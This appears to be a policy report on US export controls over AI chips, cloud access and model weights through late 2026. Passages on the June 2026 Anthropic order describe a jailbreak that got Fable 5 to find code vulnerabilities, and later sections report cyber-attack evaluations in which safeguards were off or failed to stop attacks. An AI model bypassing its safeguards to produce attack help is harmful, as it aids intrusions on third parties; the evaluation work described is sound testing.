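The American company Nvidia designs most of the best AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of Nvidia's chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest circuits. US export controls apply to these foreign companies through the foreign direct product rule. According to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, a product made entirely outside the United States can still be subject to the controls if it is the direct product of American technology or software, or if its maker used American-designed equipment.

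Export controls on AI chips create a shortfall, like that of the country in the previous section that wants 100 units of a good and gets only 20 after an export ban. Controls on chipmaking machines, and on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, slow a country's efforts to make up that shortfall with its own production. The United States has used both kinds of control, and in December 2024 it extended its rules to high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking machine.

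The comparison with uranium is weaker for monitoring use. Inspectors can compare a stock of plutonium with a reactor's needs, but they cannot tell from a count of chips what the chips were used to compute. Engineers are working on ways to check this through the chip itself, but the American controls do not depend on these methods.

*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay by a critic of the controls, traces the idea of controlling compute to researchers who worried about anyone misusing advanced AI. It says the focus narrowed to China in 2021 and 2022.

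### What the first rules covered

The first rule, issued on 7 October 2022, restricted advanced chips, items for supercomputers in China and equipment for certain Chinese chip factories, according to Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* (2022). It also barred Americans from helping those factories, even with goods that US export law didn't otherwise cover.

The 2022 rule covered only chips that calculated above a set speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 chips that exchanged data more slowly but did AI calculations just as fast. It could sell these to China without a licence.

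In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the data-exchange test. It now relies mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains as twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, times the bit length of the numbers. Each step counts twice because it contains a multiplication and an addition. So:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

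An H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It does half as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Nvidia also advertises a rate twice as high for calculations in which many of the numbers are zero, but the formula excludes that rate.

Since 2023, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more has needed a licence for China. The H100 has more than three times that. Buyers could have avoided this limit by purchasing and combining "a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips", in BIS's words (quoted in Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules*, 2023), so BIS added a second test based on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 need a licence if their density is 5.92 or more. A chip with a TPP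 of 1,800 and an area of 200 square millimetres has a density of 9, so it needs a licence.

The 2023 changes also extended the controls to about 40 countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Under the new rules, a company headquartered in China, or with a Chinese parent, also needed a licence to receive the chips anywhere in the world.

### Three tiers of countries

In January 2025, days before the Biden administration left office, BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It divided the world's countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies and partners could receive chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo still could not receive them. Companies in the middle group, which included most of the world, could buy a limited number.

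In that middle group, a company could receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. A whole country could receive the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s from 2025 to 2027, and twice that if its government signed an agreement with Washington. Large cloud companies with trusted status could build beyond these caps. In return, they had to keep at least 75 per cent of their advanced chips in the United States and allied countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

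The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which left the older controls on particular countries in place. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) noted that the United States had extended those controls to countries in the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, partly because chips were passing through them to China, and that smuggling had since appeared in Southeast Asia. It warned that if Washington restricted Southeast Asia too, the trade might move to India or Latin America. Eighteen months later, BIS added four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil to its list.

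### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to stay just under the 2023 limits. Its TPP is 2,368, and the lowest threshold that would have applied to a chip of its size was 2,400. But its memory is faster than the H100's, and TPP doesn't measure memory speed. Running a finished model often depends more on how quickly the chip can read from memory than on how quickly it can calculate. The H20 was therefore weak for training but quite good for serving users.

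The US government blocked exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 by requiring a licence. It allowed the sales that summer, and Nvidia agreed to pay it 15 per cent of the revenue from them. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

President Trump went further on 8 December 2025, when he announced that he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 to China. The following month, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and other chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An exporter must have the chips tested before shipping them, and may not send China more than half the volume it sells to American customers.

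The H200 licences also came with conditions on access. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), the exporter has to confirm that no banned user will get access to the chips, even remotely or after the sale. The Chinese importer has to screen its own customers. BIS was already trying to control what happened to chips after delivery, though only for chips it had licensed.

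### Renting what one cannot buy

A company that can't buy chips can rent remote access to someone else's. For years BIS told cloud companies that this was not an export, because they shipped nothing to the customer.

The Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia that they accessed remotely, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes Chinese cloud companies and data-centre operators expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. BIS could have stopped some of this by attaching conditions to chip exports, but Carnegie thinks officials held back because they did not yet see remote access as an imminent threat.

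### The rule of November 2026

BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 16 November 2026 and published it three days later. BIS said in its announcement that the purpose is to stop anyone from getting around the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

The central provision requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to any data centre outside the United States that the exporter knows provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from a listed group of countries. The group consists of Macau and 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them. BIS will review applications case by case.

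An H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the threshold of 12 million. National Law Review gives similar figures for other chips. Chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more do not qualify for the case-by-case review that BIS introduced for China in January.

| Chip | TPP | Number needed to exceed 12 million TPP | Below the January 2026 TPP limit for China? |
|---|---|---|---|
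| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | No |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | No |

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that the final training of its V3 model in late 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, using 2,048 H800s for roughly two months. With 758 H100s, the same work would take about five months. The threshold therefore allows a serious training run by 2024 standards, but one much smaller than the largest runs today.

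An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work between buildings, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", meaning separate sites that share work as a single pool through physical or digital links. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that indirect service counts. If a data centre rents chips to a company in Singapore, and the exporter has reason to know that this company is training a model for a Chinese company, the exporter may need a licence.

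Exporters must therefore obtain the data centre's own checks on its clients, including whether companies from the listed countries own or control any of them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden service unless the exporter resolves the doubt before the sale.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal there. Shipments to companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier reports them every month. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries where sales to any buyer now require a licence, up from about 40. Other provisions make it harder for a Chinese chip designer to have its chips manufactured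 abroad. BIS also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

Data centres may still provide any amount of computing power to Chinese companies if it serves only "commercial recommender systems" and the exporter reports the arrangement. These systems rank, filter or suggest products and content. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. Legal 500 expects the exemption to help some social media and online shopping companies.

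### From a control on shipment to a partial control on use

Under the new rule, a data centre in Norway that bought 10,000 H100s to serve European companies would need American permission to rent 800 of them, or 12.7 million TPP, to a Chinese developer two years later. This applies even though the chips would not be moved or sold. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS already had the power to license transfers, and that it treats a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" as a transfer within the foreign country.

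The rule covers chips that American companies exported long ago. A data centre that was already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Legal 500 points out that the rule does not settle what happens to a data centre that applies in time but is still waiting for a decision when the deadline passes.

BIS also reads a provision from 2023 as covering rented chips. The provision requires a licence to export chips "for an entity" from a listed country, and BIS says this includes exports to a data centre where such an entity uses more than half of the computing power. If a data centre has 1,000 H100s and rents 600 of them to a Chinese company, the rented chips provide only 9.5 million TPP, which is below the new threshold, but they make up 60 per cent of the data centre's computing power, so the 2023 provision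 applies. BIS claims that the provision has always had this meaning and invites companies that broke it to report themselves. National Law Review is openly sarcastic about the claim, which would certainly have surprised companies that had relied on the earlier advice about cloud services.

The rule is partly a use restriction because it limits what an owner may do with chips it already has. But in most cases the restriction depends on who the customer is and how much computing power it receives. A Chinese hospital group and a Chinese weapons laboratory would count the same way toward the 12 million TPP. Only the exemption for recommender systems depends on what the customer calculates, and applying it requires knowing what the chips are doing. BIS has no inspectors inside foreign data centres, so it relies on records, customer checks and the threat of cutting off future chips.

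The rule also leaves out data centres in the United States, since chips there have not been exported. A Chinese company could in principle move the work it runs on rented chips to Texas. Carnegie thinks Chinese companies have preferred third countries because American agencies have more legal and practical ability to gather intelligence in the United States. If so, after a move to Texas the controls would deny China less, but American agencies could monitor the work more easily.

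The rule may not be entirely lawful. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January (Li 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. WilmerHale notes that BIS supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed new authority to control remote access. A company that challenges the rule could use this against BIS in court.

### How much compute do the controls deny?

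The amount denied is the difference between the compute China would have had without controls and what it has now. Its current compute consists of chips bought legally, chips made in China, smuggled chips and rented compute. None of these four amounts is known exactly, and any figure for what China would have had without controls is a guess.

Chinese AI companies have fewer chips than American ones partly because they have less money to spend. In testimony to the US Congress, Chan (2026) attributed the Chinese companies' shortage to both export controls and limited capital. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. Even without controls, Chinese companies on those budgets would have bought far fewer chips than their American rivals, although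 easier access to good chips might have attracted more investment.

Legal sales seem to have added little so far. The H200 licences reportedly allow up to 75,000 chips per customer (*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, May 2026), about 99 times the number of H200s that triggers the November rule when a data centre rents them out. In a rough forecast for 2026, legally imported H200s provided about 60 per cent of the computing power that China would acquire that year, and Huawei's chips about 25 per cent. But in November, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) described Nvidia as having lost access to China's domestic market. If most of the H200s did not arrive, China has acquired much less computing power than forecast, unless other sources made up the difference. American policy explains only part of this shortfall, since Washington was willing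 to license the chips.

Smuggling is harder to measure because the people who do it hide it. Generally, a company in a country without strict controls buys the chips and resells them through intermediaries to a buyer in China. WorldECR (2025), a trade journal on export controls, lists warning signs that BIS published in May 2025, such as customers who placed their first orders only after the October 2022 controls and customers who gave home addresses for commercial quantities. A CNAS report from June 2025 used press reports and other public evidence to estimate that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The median is nearly three times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a middle-group country receive over three years, while 10,000 chips would hardly matter to a country of China's size. The evidence shows that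 smuggling happens, but the range is too wide to give much idea of how much it weakens the controls, and the estimate is for a year that is now two years past.

Claims about individual companies are weaker still. In November 2026 a former OpenAI researcher said he had found that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow them to buy. Nobody has proved this, and even if it is true, it would not show that the chips were smuggled, because the companies could have rented them.

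Rented compute may be the largest leak. Singh reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's total AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. On that estimate, the November rule could cut the 2026 total by at most a quarter. It will probably cut less, because of licences, the exemption for recommender systems, and data centres that are small or in the United States. If half of the rented compute survived, the total would fall by an eighth. Chinese companies could also buy more domestic chips to replace what they lost.

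The estimate could be well off. The May 2026 post on cloud rental says that researchers have a reasonably good idea of how many chips China makes and acquires, but not of how much compute it rents. Some also disagree about whether rented compute is useful for large training runs. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, argued that the delay in sending data to distant data centres rules this out. One of its readers disagreed, and thought Chinese limits on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle. The reader is probably right about the delay, because in training the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, and the developer can send the training data in advance. What Carnegie reports about Alibaba and ByteDance also suggests that the delay doesn't rule out training abroad.

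China's own chip production remains limited. In June 2025 the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The figure is dated, and it came from an official with an interest in showing that the controls worked. The House Select Committee on the CCP reported in 2026 that China's AI progress still depended on imported chipmaking equipment and memory, and on American chips in foreign clouds. The committee favours tighter controls, which is a reason for caution, but Chinese companies' behaviour partly supports its finding. They would have had less reason to rent chips in Malaysia if they could have bought enough good ones at home.

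The United States had almost three-quarters of the world's AI compute in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Export controls probably account for a substantial part of China's shortage, though nobody can say how much. Beijing's reluctance to buy American chips may have added to the shortage in 2026.

### Less compute, but how much less capable?

China trails the United States by much less in AI models than in computing power. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that the best Chinese models were several months or more behind the American frontier. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, further narrowed the gap between open-weight models and the leading American ones but did not close it.

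The DeepSeek example helps explain how a large shortage of chips can cause a fairly short delay. A company with 758 chips instead of 2,048, or 37 per cent as many, can still train the same model, but it finishes about three months later. If it then uses the chips to run the model, it can serve only about 37 per cent as many users, however long it waits. The example understates the smaller company's disadvantage, because developers also need chips for the experiments that come before the final run.

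Developers can also make up for missing chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP says DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot have concentrated on smaller, more efficient models. It also accuses Chinese companies of copying abilities from American models. Training a model on another model's answers is a real technique, but how much any company gained from it is disputed. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability also falls as methods improve, which helps developers who are behind.

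The chip shortage is easier to see once a model has users. Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* reports that demand for Kimi K3 at its release brought Moonshot close to the limit of its servers, and that the company stopped taking new subscriptions while it added capacity. American companies can run out of servers too, so one incident is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the calculated shortage. Such a shortage matters more as companies use AI for long tasks that keep many chips busy. Chip controls may therefore limit how widely a country can use AI more than they limit what its best model can do.

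This makes chip controls a weak tool against dangers that need only one capable model, such as help with a cyberattack, and a stronger one against dangers that need a great deal of computing power, such as running millions of AI agents at once. A lag of several months would also leave little time to negotiate a treaty unless American companies kept renewing their lead. The landmine treaty took about five years from the first American export halt. So far American companies have renewed their lead by improving their models while Chinese companies caught up with the previous generation.

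### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Critics argue that the controls create the competitor they were meant to hold back. The Cairo Review cites Huawei's effort to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China and the advanced models that DeepSeek produced despite the controls. India's missile programme offers some precedent, since embargoes helped justify developing missiles domestically.

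Supporters reply that Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway. Years before the 2022 controls, the Chinese government set up a national investment fund for chips (2014) and published its Made in China 2025 plan (2015), which aimed to replace much of the country's imports. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) describes a state-directed campaign in which China had built or announced more than 250 AI data centres by mid-2024. This supports the reply only in part, because Strider and SCSP are American organisations that see China as a strategic rival, and a building programme does not by itself show where the chips come from.

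The two sides are partly talking about different groups. The government may have wanted Chinese chips all along, but Chinese technology companies mostly preferred Nvidia's, which were better and came with CUDA, the software that most AI developers already used. Because the controls limited what these companies could buy, Huawei gained customers who would otherwise have gone elsewhere, and with them revenue and reports of problems to fix. According to Singh, large Chinese companies other than DeepSeek still depend heavily on CUDA for training.

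China's cool response to the H20 and H200 could support either side. It suggests that Beijing will give up good foreign chips to protect its own industry, as supporters of the controls would expect. But by 2025 the United States had already cut off one chip after another, which would have made any government wary of relying on it. The response therefore doesn't show what Beijing would have done if the supply had never been in doubt.

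The controls on chipmaking machines complicate the critics' argument. The chip controls have probably increased China's effort to replace Nvidia's chips with domestic ones, but the machine controls have limited how many chips that effort can produce. DeepSeek plans to train its next major model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027. If it succeeds and Huawei can make the chips in large numbers, the critics will have a much stronger case.

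## Can model weights be controlled as exports?

Chip controls are weak against dangers that need only one capable model, so a government worried about such dangers might try to control the weights themselves. The United States has tried twice. It listed some weights for export control in January 2025 but never enforced the rule. In June 2026 it ordered one company to keep two models from foreigners and withdrew the order 18 days later.

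### Copying a model

A developer who sends model weights to Malaysia still has a copy, whereas Nvidia gives up each chip it ships there and needs a factory to replace it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion numbers. If each number takes up one byte, the file is 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive and takes a little over six hours to send over a one-gigabit internet connection.

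Nuclear inspectors can notice that a kilogram of plutonium is missing, but copying a file of weights leaves the original in place, so a count of the developer's files shows no loss. The developer can't recall the copy. Even if the holder agrees to delete it, nobody can easily rule out another copy on a different drive.

Whoever holds the weights still needs chips to run the model. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 20 of them just to hold a 2.8-terabyte file. But Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that people already run smaller models on consumer hardware with freely available tools. A control on the weights therefore has to work before the first copy gets out.

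### Entry 4E091

BIS first put model weights on its control list in January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The new entry, 4E091, covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporters needed a licence to send these weights to most of the world, with broad exceptions for companies from the United States and 18 allies and partners.

A common estimate of the operations in a training run is:

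training operations ≈ 6 × numbers used per token × tokens of training data

The entry was meant for a handful of the largest models. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token (a word or part of a word) and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of their top 16-bit speed would need nearly ten months to reach the threshold.

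Published weights were exempt because American export rules generally don't apply to technology that anyone can obtain, and because licensing can't control the spread of a file that is already on the internet. BIS also judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for the time being, partly because the best of them were weaker than the best closed ones. As a result, a developer needed permission to send its weights to one company in Brazil, but not to publish them for the whole world. This gap mattered less than it might seem, because companies that sell access to a model rarely want to give the model away.

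Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it was dropping the rule. The entry on model weights stayed in the regulations until the remote-access rule of November 2026 removed it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS never enforced the entry, so the entry provides no evidence about whether licensing weights would work.

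### The order of June 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Fable 5 for the general public and a more capable model called Mythos 5. Both were closed, meaning that customers sent prompts to Anthropic's service and got answers but never received the weights.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Until further notice, the company needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, 2026). A foreign person here means roughly anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, and the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

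Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign. An internet address may show that a customer is in Chicago, but not that she is French, and a business customer may have thousands of employees using one account. So the company shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that it understood officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It conceded that probably no developer could make a model perfectly resistant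 to jailbreaks. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no company could release a new model.

The administration, by contrast, said that Amazon had raised concerns about jailbreaks and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that the jailbreak gave access to much more serious abilities, such as finding unknown vulnerabilities and writing working attack code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the finding sound minor. But the government used its claim to justify the shutdown and published no technical evidence for it, so it is hard to give its version much weight.

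On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees and to its own foreign employees. According to Mayer Brown, the listed organisations were American and run and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Mythos 5 was the stronger model, but it came back while Fable 5 remained unavailable, presumably because Commerce could name Mythos 5's users, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day to a short list of partners that the government had approved.

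Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks" (quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, and users began to regain access on 1 July, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

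The order did show that a government can stop the use of a closed model within hours. This was possible because the weights had never left Anthropic's control. If Anthropic had published them a week earlier, the same order would have achieved very little.

### Is an answer an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) found nothing new in the method but called the breadth of this letter unprecedented. The regulation that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in listed countries such as China and Russia, but the order applied equally to people with no link to military intelligence,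 including those from unlisted countries such as Canada.

The harder legal question is whether Anthropic exported anything when it answered a foreigner's prompt. Releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt is probably not a release, because the user sees neither the weights nor the code. BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology didn't count. It had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the cloud was not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that those opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026.

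Commerce could reply that a user can learn enough from a model's answers to build a rival. The Harvard Law Review answers with an analogy to ordinary software. Engineers can, with effort, work backwards from the version of a program that a computer runs to something like its source code, but the rules don't count giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. It would be strange to treat a model's answers more strictly than a program the user has and can take apart.

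The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised another theory, that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item, such as instructions for building a listed missile part. This seems to me the government's most promising argument, since the user plainly receives the answer. But it would justify controlling only certain answers, while Lutnick's letter restricted the models regardless of what anyone asked them.

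The government had a stronger case regarding Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, because giving someone the weights probably is a release of technology. Even entry 4E091, still formally in the regulations that June, covered only the weights, so it would not have applied to ordinary users.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the order a week later. In November BIS claimed authority over remote access to chips, which suggests it has not given up the broader reading.

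In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, had also asked whether Commerce had gone through the interagency review and public notice that the law requires before officials identify an emerging technology for control. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. He said that "is informed" letters don't need formal approval from the other departments that review licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). That explains the lack of review for the "is informed" letter, but it doesn't fully answer the members' question, because Lutnick had also relied on the law's separate provision for emerging technologies.

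Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department. He also said companies now knew BIS had tools to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the president's executive order of 2 June. Under that order, developers may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. The scheme is officially voluntary, but after the Fable order few companies will want to risk declining.

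### What open-weight rivals can already do

The four members of Congress also asked whether open-weight models had the ability that worried Commerce. Five weeks later, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), published some evidence. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports how the Chinese model did on two tests shortly before Moonshot released its weights.

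ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's engine for running web code and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

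The second test, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model got ten attempts.

| Model | Average step reached, of 32 | Full attacks completed, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Best closed American models | 28.5 | 6 or 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | not given |

One success in ten sounds poor, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, then:

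chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 0.1, ten attempts give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, about the same as one attempt with the best closed models. But a real company might notice the first failure. Ten attempts are also too few to measure *p* well, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

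The test also made the attack easier than usual. The network had no defenders, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a way through. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it a way in. They ran the American models with their safeguards switched off, so the scores overstate the help ordinary customers would get from those models. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The agencies also based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone.

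UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's later analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared the newer GLM-5.3 with closed models and found a gap at the upper end of the four-to-seven-month range.

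The measured gap between open-weight and closed models depends heavily on how hard the test is. In November 2026 the evaluation company Vals reported that a DeepSeek model had met 73 per cent of the goals in two simulated break-ins, against 81 per cent for a restricted OpenAI model. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, an attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model. The gap in goals met was larger in the harder scenario, where DeepSeek met 21 of 31 and OpenAI's model met 27. At the start of December, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a test on a better-protected network with no planted way in. Both OpenAI models named in the title broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released only months earlier, never did. Open-weight models may be catching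 up at attacking poorly defended networks while closed models become able to break into harder targets.

An American control on closed weights can therefore delay access to some abilities by perhaps half a year. It can't keep them from anyone for long, because Moonshot, DeepSeek and GLM's developer are Chinese companies that don't need a US licence to publish their own models.

### Theft and distillation

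A foreign government that wants an American model could try to steal the weights instead of waiting for an open-weight release. Export law does little to prevent this, because it relies on exporters applying for licences, which a thief would not do. Developers have to rely on security, for instance by limiting how many people can reach the file and how fast data can leave the servers. They can slow the outgoing connection and still serve users, because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. Cutting the speed from one gigabit per second to a hundredth of that would increase the time needed to copy out the 2.8-terabyte file from six hours to about 26 days, which gives the developer more time to notice.

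Distillation lets a developer imitate a model without obtaining its weights. The developer sends the model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The second model isn't an exact copy, and the developer still needs chips and a reasonably capable model to start from. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of extracting abilities from Claude in this way. Controlling only the export of weights would not prevent this, because no weights cross a border. Restricting access to the model might, but a determined company can open accounts through intermediaries, and each of its questions may look like ordinary use.

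The Decoder suggested that distillation could help explain why Kimi K3 did so badly on ExploitBench compared with the leading American models. This is plausible if the public versions of those models refuse to write attack code, since Kimi K3 would then have had few examples to learn from. If so, safeguards on a closed model not only prevent its misuse but also limit what other models can learn from it. But nobody has shown how much of Kimi K3's training relied on other models' answers, and Moonshot may have focused on other capabilities.

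### Encryption and intrusion software

Governments had tried to control software exports before. Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, because its spies wanted to read foreign messages. Companies could usually export only weakened versions. Netscape's web browser, for example, used 128-bit keys at home and 40-bit keys abroad. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them all. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a 40-bit key in eight days with borrowed machines.

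The stronger software spread abroad despite the controls. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case. His supporters later printed the source code as books, which anyone could lawfully export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into a computer. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption method, persuaded federal judges in California that source code was speech protected by the US Constitution. American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals, and in January 2000 the government lifted most of the controls. Ordinary web software continued to support some of the weakened encryption, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick modern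 browsers into using it.

The weights of a leading AI model are easier to contain than encryption was, because reproducing a large model takes thousands of chips, while a good programmer anywhere could write an encryption program from a published description. Bernstein's argument may also be weaker for weights, since programmers read source code to learn how something works, and nobody can learn much by reading trillions of numbers. The two cases are more alike once a model is public. Prosecuting whoever released it would not remove the copies already abroad, just as prosecuting Zimmermann would not have removed PGP from foreign computers.

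The second precedent began in December 2013, when the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls related to intrusion software to their list, in response to reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments. They defined intrusion software broadly as software that evades monitoring or defeats a computer's protections in order to take data or run outside instructions. The controls covered the products used to create, deliver or operate such software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

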